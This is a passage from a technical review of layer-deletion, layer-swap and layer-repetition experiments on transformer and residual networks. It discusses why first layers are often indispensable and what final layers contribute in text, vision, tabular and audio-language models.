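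Removing only the attention or MLP part of a block can reduce accuracy more than removing the whole block. DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its accuracy when Viespoli and Nanni removed ten whole blocks, but only 89.5% when they removed ten MLP parts and 83.7% when they removed ten attention parts. One possible reason is that an MLP normally receives a stream that the attention part of its block has just added to. If only the attention part is missing, the MLP still runs, but on input unlike what it was trained on, and passes the result on. The comparison is not exact, because the three rankings used to choose what to remove may have selected different blocks.

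Kousar and Zia tested the networks one block at a time. In each block, they removed only the mixer, the part that moves information between positions, and replaced its output with its average. Accuracy fell by a mean of 2.10 points in DeiT-Small and 1.66 points in Swin-T, both of which use only attention. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with Mamba mixers, it fell by a mean of 0.34 points, with a range from 0.08 to 1.13. All three networks have 12 mixers, so the number of mixers can't explain the difference.

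DeiT-Small lost only 1.4 points when the first mixer's output was replaced with its average, less than the mean loss for that network. Applying the same shift with its coordinates shuffled, as a control, lost 10.1 points. The residual stream is therefore sensitive to disturbance at that depth, even though removing the mixer's own contribution does little damage. In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled shifts did almost equal damage on average, so that network's small losses mostly reflect where the disturbance enters.

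*First Attentions Last* (2025) omits the attention part of each ViT-B block in turn. The final block's attention part stands out, perhaps because the classifier takes its input directly from that block.

### Changing the order instead of deleting

Swapping two neighbouring layers separates a layer's contribution from its place in the sequence. Let a and b be the additions that two successive layers compute from whatever stream they receive, and h the stream before them. The intact network, the swap and the deletion of the first layer then give:

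Intact: h + a(h) + b(h + a(h))

Swapped: h + b(h) + a(h + b(h))

First layer deleted: h + b(h)

After layers a and b are swapped, both still add to the stream, but each computes its addition from an input unlike those it was trained on. If each layer computes nearly the same thing whether or not the other has already run, the swap changes very little, but deleting layer a still removes everything it would have added.

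Lad and colleagues found that swapping adjacent interior layers did less harm than deleting one. They take this as a sign that some of the models' operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order, but they say this needs further experiments. The result also shows that a layer can be useful even if deleting it does little harm, because if the interior layers added nothing useful, keeping both in the wrong order would be no better than losing one.

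Veit and colleagues had already scrambled their residual network more thoroughly by swapping random pairs of blocks, not only neighbours. They left the downsampling blocks in place. The error rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

Balef and colleagues found that the tabular models, especially TabPFN(v2), are generally sensitive to swaps, and considerably more so than language models. They suggest that some layers have adapted to one another, so that each depends on the output of the layer before it. They also point out that a swap disturbs two layers at once, which makes recovery harder, but this is equally true in language models, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

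These models can therefore lose many of their middle and late layers with little drop in performance, but they still depend on the order of the layers they have, which a deletion sweep alone would not have shown.

### Is there a text model with an irreplaceable middle layer?

*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) maps SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters and 30 layers, and the result seems to break the pattern. Disturbing layer 11 multiplied the model's perplexity by about 635, far more than disturbing any other layer, and layers 8 to 10 were also fragile. Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" because the model does better when they are disturbed.

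Wietrzykowski got these figures by replacing each layer's weights with the average of the two neighbouring layers' weights, not by deleting the layer. The altered layer still runs and adds something to the stream, but training did not shape what it adds. In Li and Janson's terms, the damage includes spoofing as well as deletion.

The average may barely resemble the layer it replaces. Wietrzykowski found a correlation of about -0.5 between the change in weights from one layer to the next and the change that follows. Unrelated weights would give the same correlation, though Wietrzykowski interprets it as an oscillation through the depth of the network. If three successive layers have independent weights W1, W2 and W3, each with variance v, the differences W2 - W1 and W3 - W2 share only W2, with opposite signs, so their covariance is -v. Each difference has variance 2v, so the correlation is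 -v/2v, or -0.5.

The average usually did little harm, which is striking if it is that arbitrary. Perplexity rose by less than 30% for 18 of the 28 layers that have two neighbours. This is consistent with the tolerance of interior layers in larger text models.

Layer 11 is a real exception in this model, because it also stood out under a different disturbance. Adding random noise to its weights raised perplexity from 22.6 to 4,323, the largest increase among the 13 layers in that test. But both disturbances leave the layer running with wrong weights, and removing it may do much less harm. Replacing layer 11 with an identity skip would show whether it does.

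The evidence that some layers harm the model is weak. Averaging lowered perplexity by 0.6% at layer 17 but raised it by 5% at layer 14. Only the noise test lowered it at both layers, to 18.5 and 19.4. The same noise also lowered perplexity slightly at layer 5, which Wietrzykowski doesn't class as an anti-layer. The test set has only ten sentences, so chance differences on a few words could produce gains of this size.

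The map also lists an effect of exactly zero for the first and last layers. Each has only one neighbour, so there was nothing to average, and the zeros probably mean that neither was tested. The last layer is not redundant, since adding noise to its weights raised perplexity to 1,289.

### Removing experts from a layer

Two other studies from 2026 remove experts at different depths in mixture-of-experts models like the Thinker, but leave the rest of the layer running.

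*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) examines a model with 40 layers. Disabling some of the experts in the first 30 layers harmed the model much more than disabling some in the last ten. With 30% of the experts disabled in every layer, the model gave acceptable answers to 150 of 300 prompts. With schedules that disabled experts mainly in the late layers, it answered up to 255 acceptably.

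*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that, of the six layers tested in OLMoE-1B-7B, the last is the most sensitive to removing experts. The model has 16 layers and uses eight experts per token in each. Removing the three with the highest routing weights raised the loss by 0.214 nats in the last layer and by no more than 0.061 nats in any of the other five.

With seven of the eight experts removed, the median increase in loss stayed below 0.02 nats at every layer tested, including the last. But in the last layer, loss rose by more than 2.6 nats at the worst 5% of positions. An average over many tokens can therefore make a layer look mildly useful everywhere when it is vital at a few positions.

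The two results are compatible, because averaging over the last ten layers could easily hide one sensitive layer at the end. Neither study shows the effect of removing a whole layer, since attention and the remaining experts still contribute.

### Which features recur

The table sets the sweeps beside the Thinker's. The rows are not on a common scale, because the scores and interventions differ.

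| Study | Network | Intervention and score | Most damaging | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Thinker, 48 layers | One layer; accuracy on 40 audio clips | First layer, 65 points | 10 points at most in the interior |
| Veit and colleagues | VGG, 15 layers | One layer; CIFAR-10 accuracy | Every layer, down to guessing | No tolerant layers |
| Veit and colleagues | Residual network, 110 layers | One block; CIFAR-10 accuracy | Downsampling blocks, modest | No noticeable change |
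| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, 32 layers | One layer; loss on the Pile | First layer | Almost imperceptible |
| Lad and colleagues | 16 text models, 12 to 48 layers | One layer; agreement on the Pile | First layer, often also the last | 72% to 95% agreement |
| Borobia and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B, 24 layers | One layer; accuracy on two tests | Layer 15, then layer 0 | Generally small in late layers |
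| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Mamba, 48 layers | One layer; probability of the right name | Layers 0 and 39 | About half removable together |
| Balef and colleagues | Six tabular models | One layer; ROC-AUC on 49 tasks | Early layers, less so in two models | Little or none |
| Viespoli and Nanni | ViT-Base, 12 blocks | One block, chosen by similarity; ImageNet accuracy | 7 points | No full sweep |
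| Viespoli and Nanni | DINOv2-Giant, 40 blocks | Ten blocks together; ImageNet accuracy | 1.6% of its accuracy | No full sweep |
| Kousar and Zia | MambaVision-T, 12 mixers | One mixer, set to its average; ImageNet accuracy | An attention mixer, 1.13 points | 0.34 points on average |
| Wietrzykowski | SmolLM2-135M, 30 layers | Weights averaged from neighbours; perplexity on ten sentences | Layer 11, 635-fold | Under 30% for 18 layers |

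The most consistent feature of text models is a critical layer at the very start. It appears in all 16 models that Lad and colleagues tested, in Mamba, and in Abbes and colleagues' sweep of Qwen3-8B. It is much less consistent outside text. The residual networks and DeiT-Small show no sign of it, and it is weak in two of the tabular models. Part of the difference may come from where layer numbering starts, because "layer 0" can be the first real processing of the input in one network and a late step in another.

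Small losses from deleting an interior layer are nearly as common, but they require skip connections and, it seems, a fair amount of depth. ViT-Base has skip connections and still lost 7 points when one block was deleted. The text models in these whole-layer sweeps have at most about eight billion parameters, so the results don't directly show that the largest current models tolerate deletion as well.

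A low average can also hide individual interior layers that matter a great deal. The exceptions found by true deletions may matter because few other layers can do the same job. Downsampling blocks are the only ones that change the resolution, layer 15 of Qwen3.5-0.8B is one of six with full attention, and layer 39 of Mamba moves names that the model needs at the end. This is a guess from three networks. If it is right, important interior layers should be more common in networks that mix different kinds of layer, which further sweeps could test.

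Deleting the last layer does severe damage in many text models, little in the tabular models, and almost none in Pythia 6.9B by one measure. There is therefore no standard result against which to compare the Thinker's L47, which seemed necessary for a valid answer on one clip but not for accuracy across 40 clips.

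## Why is the first layer so often indispensable?

Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every text model on which Lad and colleagues tried it, and it lowered the Thinker's accuracy by 65 points. There are two main explanations. One is that the first layer combines neighbouring tokens, so that fragments become words and words pick up some of their context. The other is that it converts token vectors from their initial coordinates to those the later layers use. Without it, every later layer would receive input in the wrong coordinates, whatever else the first layer computes.

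The first layer may be indispensable because it combines tokens, because it translates them, or both. These explanations are testable because only the layer's attention part can combine tokens, while translating a token needs no information from other positions.

### Joining fragments into words

Language models often split a long word such as "refurbishments" into several tokens, none of which has the meaning of the whole word. Lad and colleagues call the reassembly of such words detokenization, and propose it as the first of four stages in a language model's computation. As evidence, they report that attention in early layers falls mostly on the few tokens just before the current one, and becomes less local with depth. Some early attention heads also seem to specialise in words of several tokens. They compared 16-token sequences that end in a four-token word with sequences that do not.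 In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, they found a head in which the word's last token attends most strongly to its first, a pattern missing from the other sequences.

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not whether the model needs it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tests this by zeroing MLP outputs at the second token and scoring how well the model still builds a word's standard representation from its fragments. Zeroing layer 1's output lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing layer 0's did similar damage. Zeroing the output of a layer beyond layer 3 left the score above 0.93. In layer 1, attention brings in a small signal that identifies the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second fragment's own vector.

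These results place word assembly near the start of the network, but not specifically in the first layer. The head in Pythia 2.8B is in layer 2, and the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 matter about equally. Three-token words also take about three more layers to assemble than two-token words. If word assembly explained the damage, deleting layer 1 should be nearly as harmful as deleting layer 0. But Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer of Pythia 6.9B was crucial. A model that could not join fragments should still handle common words, since most of them are single tokens.

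### Translating the embedding

Lad and colleagues themselves give the second explanation. They describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that moves each token's vector into the coordinates of the residual stream, and they say that the model joins tokens immediately after it. Their claim that the first layer depends only on the current token may be a good approximation, but it isn't strictly true, because the layer's attention can already draw on earlier tokens.

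Much of the supporting evidence comes from the first MLP of GPT-2 small, known as MLP 0. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Knocking out MLP 0 made the model favour the wrong name, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. Knocking out all eleven others together did about as much damage as knocking out MLP 0 alone. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) also found MLP 0 highly important for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", and suggests that it acts as a "further embedding". An MLP cannot move information between positions, so these results favour translation, although MLP 0 can also process information that the first layer's attention has just brought in from other positions.

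*Copy Suppression* (2023) tested whether the later layers of GPT-2 small use the original embedding at all. Write E for a token's raw embedding and g_0 for everything that layer 0 adds to it. The experiment subtracted E from the stream straight after layer 0. Leaving aside the separate vector for the token's position, the later layers receive:

Intact: E + g_0

Embedding subtracted: g_0

Layer 0 deleted: E

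Across 3,000 documents, subtracting E lowered the average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers can therefore do without E, but replacing layer 0 with an identity skip leaves them only E and removes the term that layer 0 adds, which they need.

GPT-2 small may be a special case, because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute its predictions. A raw embedding left in the stream raises the score of the token the model has just read, which is rarely the right next token. The Thinker has a separate output matrix, so its later layers have less need to remove E.

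Another clue is that Lad and colleagues' models spread their predictions over many words after the deletion. Unfamiliar input could have this effect, but so could a loss of context. Comparing the predictions with word frequencies would help distinguish the two, because a model that had lost only the context could still assign common words higher probabilities. Predictions much flatter than the word frequencies would point to unfamiliar input.

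### Attention sinks

A more specific form of the second explanation concerns the first token of the text. In many language models, heads in the middle layers direct most of their attention to this token, called an attention sink, although it carries little meaning. Its vector also contains a few values, called massive activations, that can be 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual size.

Massive activations and attention sinks occur together. Each layer rescales vectors before using them, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that this rescaling turns a vector with massive activations into one that is nearly the same for every text. This gives attention heads a fixed target. Attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can attend there and stay inactive. Deleting the layer that creates the massive activations could therefore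 make many later heads add output to the stream where they would normally add almost none.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in LLaMA3 8B and left everything else in place. The share of heads in a layer for which that token was an attention sink fell from its normal 85% to 100% to zero. The token's vector, which is at least 100 times as long as the others in the intact model, became no more than twice as long.

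They also prove that one very long vector makes a single direction dominate the stream. If the first token's vector has squared length M, and the squared lengths of all the others add up to R, that direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. For a vector 100 times as long as each of 1,000 others, that is 10,000/11,000, or 91%. The later layers of such a model were trained on a stream with this shape, and losing the massive activations changes it.

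Attention sinks can't be the general reason first layers are critical, because the massive activations often start later. They appear at layer 5 in Pythia 410M (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues), around layer 2 in Llama-2 (*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, 2026), and at layer 7 in an example in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). Yet deleting the first layer of Pythia 410M was still catastrophic in Lad and colleagues' sweep. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds that the sinks themselves first form in the middle layers during training, and never in the lowest layers.

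Qwen3-30B-A3B is a text model of the Thinker's size and family. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) traced its massive activations to three of its 6,144 experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Removing all three eliminated the massive activations and raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing experts at random left it at 8.71. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found the same three experts in a later version of the model, so they seem to survive further training.

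If the Thinker has kept these experts, deleting L0 doesn't remove them, though it may change their input so much that they stop working. Even that probably wouldn't explain the whole loss. Without the three experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on MMLU, a four-option text test, fell from 77.8% to 56.0%, whereas the Thinker scored at most 35% on its own four-option test without L0. The Qwen3-30B-A3B result may also help explain why the Thinker can lose L1, L2 or L3, since each deletion would remove only one of the three experts.

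### Models with strong encoders

If an encoder has already read or translated the input, the first layer after it should matter less. The tabular models fit this prediction, since TabICL and LimiX-2M depend less on their early layers than the others do. Balef and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly put the encoder's output into a form that suits the residual stream, which is the translation explanation. But an encoder can also combine information, so the comparison fits the reading explanation too.

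TabICL and TabPFN(v1) allow the cleanest comparison. Both have a main stack of 12 layers, with 2.1 million parameters per layer. TabPFN(v1) passes the table to this stack through simple linear maps, whereas TabICL first processes it with six smaller transformer layers, three for columns and three for rows. The two LimiX models are harder to compare because each layer of LimiX-16M has about seven times as many parameters as a layer of LimiX-2M, so deleting one may simply remove more computation.

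Some vision models tolerate the loss of far more early layers. VGGT and its successors π³ and VGGT-Ω estimate the camera positions and 3D shape of a scene from several images. An image encoder processes the images, and then the aggregator, a stack of 36 or 48 transformer layers, combines information across the images.

Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, studied the aggregators by interval deletion, bypassing every possible run of consecutive layers, from layer i to layer j, without retraining. A stack of L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs, so there were 1,176 for each of the two 48-layer models and 666 for the 36-layer model, or 3,018 in total. For each run, they measured the rise in seven errors, four for the camera's path and three for the scene's shape. Because the errors have different units, they divided each rise by the largest rise in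 the same error from any run, then averaged the seven results. Plotting this average against both i and j separates the effect of where a deletion starts from that of how many layers it removes.

All three models had a broad region of early layers that they could skip with little damage, and a narrower one near the end. Deletions that included layers between these two regions did more damage. The text models show nearly the opposite pattern at the start of the stack.

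Zhang and colleagues then searched for the best run, or pair of runs, to delete. A 48-layer model has 213,052 such choices, so they estimated the damage from each pair by adding the damage from its two runs. The estimate was close when the early deletion stayed well inside the early region, but less accurate when it reached the edge. They also replaced each deleted run with a linear map. The table shows average errors on new scenes before and after these changes.

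| Model | Layers deleted | Camera position error | Camera rotation error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 18 of 48 | 0.31 to 0.33 m | 9.99° to 9.07° | 1.11 to 1.11 m |
| π³ | 16 of 36 | 0.36 to 0.37 m | 10.59° to 10.92° | 1.18 to 1.20 m |
| VGGT | 10 of 48 | 0.90 to 1.12 m | 9.90° to 12.05° | 1.12 to 1.13 m |

The linear maps are evidence for translation. Zhang and colleagues fitted each map to turn the vectors that enter a deleted run of layers into the vectors that would normally leave it. Each map works on one token at a time, so it cannot move information between tokens or images, yet the maps substantially reduced the damage. At least part of the damage therefore came from vectors being in the wrong form, rather than from a failure to combine information.

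Zhang and colleagues leave the cause of the early redundancy open. It could come from the encoder's pretrained features, the architecture, the training objective or the training dynamics.

The early layers after an encoder can still be indispensable. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) studied Gemma-4, a language model that also accepts images, and zeroed MLP outputs at the image tokens only. Doing this in layers 4 to 6 raised the average loss on 80 answers from 0.653 to 1.274, and the loss rose on every answer. In layers 13 to 15, it raised the average only to 0.663. Gemma-4 has to bring images into a stream that it also uses for text, which may require more translation than an image-only model needs, but this experiment doesn't test that.

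### Why does L0 still matter after an audio encoder?

According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the Thinker's audio encoder has about 650 million parameters, was trained on 20 million hours of audio, and produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound. Its attention covers windows of one to eight seconds, so it has already combined neighbouring sounds before L0 runs, which is roughly equivalent to joining word fragments in text.

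But only the sound passes through this encoder. The question and the answer options reach L0 as raw token embeddings, as they would in a text model. In TabICL, by contrast, the encoder processes the whole table, and in the VGGT family it processes every image. Deleting L0 from the Thinker therefore sends raw text embeddings to the next layer, which could account for much of the 65-point loss.

L0 may also need to translate the audio encoder's output for later layers. The encoder was trained with its own decoder, while L0 came from a text model. Later training on sound and text together could have brought their representations closer, but L0 may still be needed at the audio positions.

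One result from Fan and colleagues fits poorly with a strict version of the translation explanation. On the Kennedy clip, the Thinker still gave a valid answer without L0. If no later layer could use its input, the reply should have been garbled. One clip is weak evidence, but this suggests that some of the text remained usable.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the explanations, researchers could replace the first layer with something that translates each token but cannot use its context. For text, a lookup table would work. For each token in the vocabulary, they would average what the first layer adds across many contexts, then add that average wherever the token appears. *Copy Suppression* defines a similar "effective embedding" by switching off attention so that the result depends only on the token itself.

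Simpler replacements would show what kind of translation matters. Each row below keeps everything that the row above it keeps, and adds something.

| Replacement for the first layer's addition | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Nothing (identity skip) | Only the raw embedding |
| One average for all tokens | A constant offset |
| A fitted linear map with a constant | Linear translation of each token |
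| A lookup table | Everything that depends on the token alone |
| The intact layer | The use of context as well |

If the lookup table restored nearly all of the lost performance, the damage would come from losing translation, defined broadly as any processing of one token at a time. If most of the loss remained, the layer's use of context would be the better explanation. Scoring single-token words separately from words split into several tokens would show how much of the remaining loss comes from joining fragments. Running the intact layer only at the first token, and skipping it everywhere else, would show how much depends on attention sinks.

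A linear map could work for the Thinker's audio positions, but a lookup table would not, because the encoder's vectors do not come from a fixed vocabulary. The text positions would need a separate map, since Zhang and colleagues prove that sharing one map between two kinds of token increases the error whenever their best maps differ.

*From Semantics to Readout* (2026) shows how to limit the deletion to chosen positions. In a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned to predict when a sound occurs, it bypassed a layer only at the audio tokens within the predicted time window. As a control, it bypassed the layer at the same number of randomly chosen audio tokens. At layer 16, the share of samples with a worse result was 26 percentage points higher for the deletion within the window than for the control.

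An experimenter could use the same method to bypass L0 at the audio positions alone, then add the linear map there and check whether "assassination" forms again on the Kennedy clip. If it did, L0's contribution to hearing would be mainly translation. Otherwise, L0 would probably be combining sounds or processing them in a way that no linear map can reproduce.

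## What do the last layers contribute?

A language model's read-out rescales the residual stream to a standard length and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. The layers before it must therefore leave the stream pointing towards the right token and away from the wrong ones. Lad and colleagues divide this work into two stages. In prediction ensembling, which starts around the middle of the network, many components raise the logits of plausible next tokens. In residual sharpening, the last few layers remove leftover features and set how confident the prediction is.

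### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

The evidence for these stages comes mainly from individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. Multiplying the scaled vector by the read-out matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classifies neurons by their effects on token logits. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens and has little effect on most others. One in GPT-2 medium promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. For both kinds, the distribution of effects across tokens has high kurtosis, so a few tokens receive unusually large effects. The skew is positive for prediction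 neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

Lad and colleagues counted prediction neurons and suppression neurons at every depth in 11 models. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are densest at about 85% of the depth. Over the same range, the logit lens shows the intermediate prediction moving quickly towards the final one. Then prediction neurons thin out, suppression neurons outnumber them, and the MLPs add their longest vectors to the residual stream. The intermediate prediction keeps approaching the final one after prediction neurons decline, sometimes even faster, so Lad and colleagues propose a separate last stage.

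The order of the two stages seems robust. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found it in five copies of GPT-2 medium with different random starting weights, and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that both kinds of neuron also tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B. The number of these neurons varies much more between models. Lad and colleagues found several times as many in most Phi models as in GPT-2 or Pythia.

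They also tested whether the neurons work as a group. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether the next token would be "ing" from the activity of the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons. Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and groups of prediction neurons beat the model's own average accuracy. The classifiers had an easier task than the model, since they made a yes-or-no prediction while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. The advantage of groups is consistent with the idea that many neurons contribute overlapping evidence, so that losing a few does little harm.

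### Does the last stage sharpen the prediction?

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 nats, while probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 0.59. Entropy often falls through to the last layer, as it should if the last layers only sharpen the prediction. But in some Pythia models, Lad and colleagues found that it rises again in the final layers. They suggest that suppression neurons can also reduce overconfidence in a prediction.

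*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* provides evidence for this second role. A neuron that suppresses year tokens is far more active when the next token is a year. A possible explanation is that the neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and keeps the prediction neurons from pushing the probability too high.

The same paper describes entropy neurons, which change confidence without favouring any token. An entropy neuron adds a long vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. The rescaling before the read-out then shrinks everything else in the stream, so all the logits move closer together. If this halves two logits from 4 and 1 to 2 and 0.5, the leading token's probability falls from 95% to 82%.

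Deleting a last layer that mainly adjusts confidence could therefore leave multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged.

### Running late layers twice

Lad and colleagues also tested repeating layers instead of deleting them. They ran a block of three or five successive layers twice and varied where the block started. If late layers sharpen the prediction, a second pass should sharpen it further, and repeating late blocks did lower the entropy of the output.

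Benchmark scores also improved when the repeated block lay at about 80% to 90% of the depth, in tests that included Qwen 2.5 models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The second pass therefore probably improved the ranking of the candidates as well as the confidence in the leading one. Lower entropy alone would not show this, because the model could just have become more confident in its mistakes.

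The gain suggests that these layers make small corrections, as in the tabular models that improved when a layer ran twice. But the model may not need every one of these layers, even if repeating their corrections helps.

### Does delivery take up half the network?

Csordás and colleagues looked for the point at which layers stop building on one another. Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For each skipped layer, they calculated the relative change in what every later layer l added to the stream, with h for the intact run and h' for the run with the skip:

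‖(h_(l+1) - h_l) - (h'_(l+1) - h'_l)‖ / ‖h_(l+1) - h_l‖

A value of 0 means layer l added the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the vector itself. Another measure was how far the output probabilities moved.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed much of the later layers' computation, while skipping one in the second half changed far less of it but affected the output about as much. The late layers thus seem to contribute separately to the prediction rather than produce intermediate results for one another.

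In a second experiment, they skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half of the network now had very little effect, apart from a few near the top. Layers in the second half therefore contribute almost entirely to predicting the next token.

Some of this follows from the layers' position. A layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in a subsequent layer, so the last layer cannot affect them at all, and the layers just before it have few chances to. But a layer at the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B still has about 40 layers of attention after it, so its position does not explain the drop there. The vectors that layers add also become shorter relative to the residual stream in the second half, until the last few layers. Skipping one of these shorter additions barely changes the input to later layers, which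 may partly explain why their computations change little.

Csordás and colleagues report the largest change at any position in any of the ten problems. The small effects are convincing because even the worst case was small, but the effect on the current prediction is less convincing because a layer that mattered for a single token would still score highly. The result is therefore compatible with Lad and colleagues' finding that most top predictions stay the same when any one interior layer is removed.

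An experiment on arithmetic supports the division at the midpoint. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) tested a 32-layer model on three-digit additions that it normally gets right, and set the attention output to zero in every layer from a chosen one to the end. Accuracy collapsed when the chosen layer was 16 or earlier, but was essentially unchanged when it was 17 or later. By layer 17, the last token's position already held all the information from the rest of the problem that was needed to produce the answer.

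In these Llama models, finishing the current prediction seems to take up about half the network, but not all of that is output delivery in the narrow sense of turning an available answer into valid text. The arithmetic experiment left the late MLPs running, and they may still have been computing the sum. In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens's top candidates start to match the final ones around the midpoint and get closer to them in later layers, which looks more like gradually choosing an answer than formatting one at the end.

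The boundary also differs between models. Qwen3-32B doesn't begin to combine information across tokens until around layer 40 of 64, and Csordás and colleagues note that it seems to use all its layers. The Thinker belongs to the same generation of models, so its second half may not be devoted to delivery either. If it is, L47 would be only the end of a long delivery process.

### Two labels or 5,000 bins

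In tabular models, the importance of the last layer can depend on what the network has to output. Balef and colleagues found that deleting it did little harm in classification, including tasks with more than two classes. They then repeated the deletions on six regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, using the four models that support regression. The last layer mattered for regression in both TabPFN models, but still not in the two LimiX models.

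Balef and colleagues suggest that the reason is TabPFN's decoder, which turns the final state into a prediction. For regression, the decoder has to distinguish between as many as 5,000 bins that cover the range of possible values. They compare this with residual sharpening in language models, which have even larger vocabularies.

The use of different metrics could also explain the contrast. The main classification tests used ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the examples. The regression tests used root-mean-square error, which also rises if every prediction is a little too high. When Balef and colleagues read out predictions at each depth, the ranking of the predicted numbers stopped improving before the last layers but the error kept falling, so the last layers were mostly adjusting the values.

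The LimiX models help separate the two explanations, because their last layer showed no special role on the same error score. Their regression decoders have as many parameters as a decoder that outputs a single number would have.

| Model and task | What the decoder outputs | Main score | Deleting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN models, classification | At most ten classes | ROC-AUC | Little harm |
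| LimiX models, classification | At most ten classes | ROC-AUC | Little harm |
| TabPFN models, regression | Up to 5,000 bins | Root-mean-square error | Clear harm |
| LimiX models, regression | Apparently one number | Root-mean-square error | Little harm |

The output format seems to explain this pattern better than the score does, although LimiX and TabPFN also differ in other ways. Training the same network once with 5,000 bins and once with a single output would be a cleaner test.

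The last layers contribute even in classification. Deleting the final layers of TabPFN(2.5) changed how certain its predictions were, which ROC-AUC largely does not measure.

### Could position alone make both ends costly?

The first and last layers also differ from the rest because of their position. Deleting the first layer changes the input to every later layer. Later layers often offset the damage from a deletion (self-repair), but no layer comes after the last one to do this. An ablation map might therefore show large performance drops at both ends even if no layer had a special function.

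A simple model shows that this is possible. Take 48 layers that all do the same job, each adding a vector of the same length in the same direction to a stream that starts at zero. Deleting layer l, counting from 1, removes 1/l of what the stream would have held at that point. Suppose later layers pass this error on, but each one corrects 4% of what remains. The error at the end is then:

(1/l) × 0.96^(48 - l)

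This gives an ablation effect of 14.7% for the first layer, 1.6% for the 24th and 2.1% for the last. The effect is larger at both ends than in the middle, and by far the largest at the first layer, even though every layer does the same thing. Large effects at both ends are therefore not enough to show that the layers there have special functions.

But the model also predicts that deleting neighbouring layers should do similar damage. Deleting the second layer should do about half as much damage as deleting the first, at 7.6%. But in Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found that the first layer was crucial and the next layers barely mattered. Wietrzykowski's map of SmolLM2-135M is also too uneven to fit this prediction. Replacing a layer's weights with its neighbours' average raised perplexity by 2,737% at layer 1, 186% at layer 2 and 2,396% at layer 8. Near the end, the increases were 115%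 at layer 24, 19% at layer 26 and 212% at layer 28. The smaller differences may be noise, but the large ones need an explanation besides depth.

Removing a network's first or last layers does not always hurt performance much. Deleting the last layer of a tabular classifier does little harm, although there are no later layers to compensate. Zhang and colleagues' 3D vision models can also lose a long run of early layers without much harm, even though every later layer then receives altered input.

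### Evidence that does not come from deletion

The objection from position applies only to measurements of the damage from deleting layers, so other kinds of evidence can show whether the last layers have a specialised function. For example, researchers can find the switch from prediction to suppression neurons in the weights, without damaging the network. Training may well put these neurons in the last layers because they can act directly on the read-out there, but those layers would still have a specialised function.

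In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream. They define displacement as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between a layer's input and its output. In the models they tested, displacement is usually below 0.1 in the middle layers, an angle of less than 37 degrees, and much larger at or near the last layer.

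The increase in displacement from the second-to-last layer to the last grows during training. Multiplied by 100, it was 1.03 in Pythia 1B a fifth of the way through training and 11.2 at the end. In OLMo 7B it grew from 4.94 to 10.3. The last layer's position stayed the same throughout, so position alone can't explain the growth.

Shibata and colleagues also moved the jump. When they penalised a large displacement in the last layer only, the jump shifted to the layer before. When they spread the penalty over all layers, with more weight on the later ones, the models did better on standard tasks. Training therefore produces the jump, and its exact location is flexible. A layer may be critical because training happened to concentrate the work there, even if another layer could have done it.

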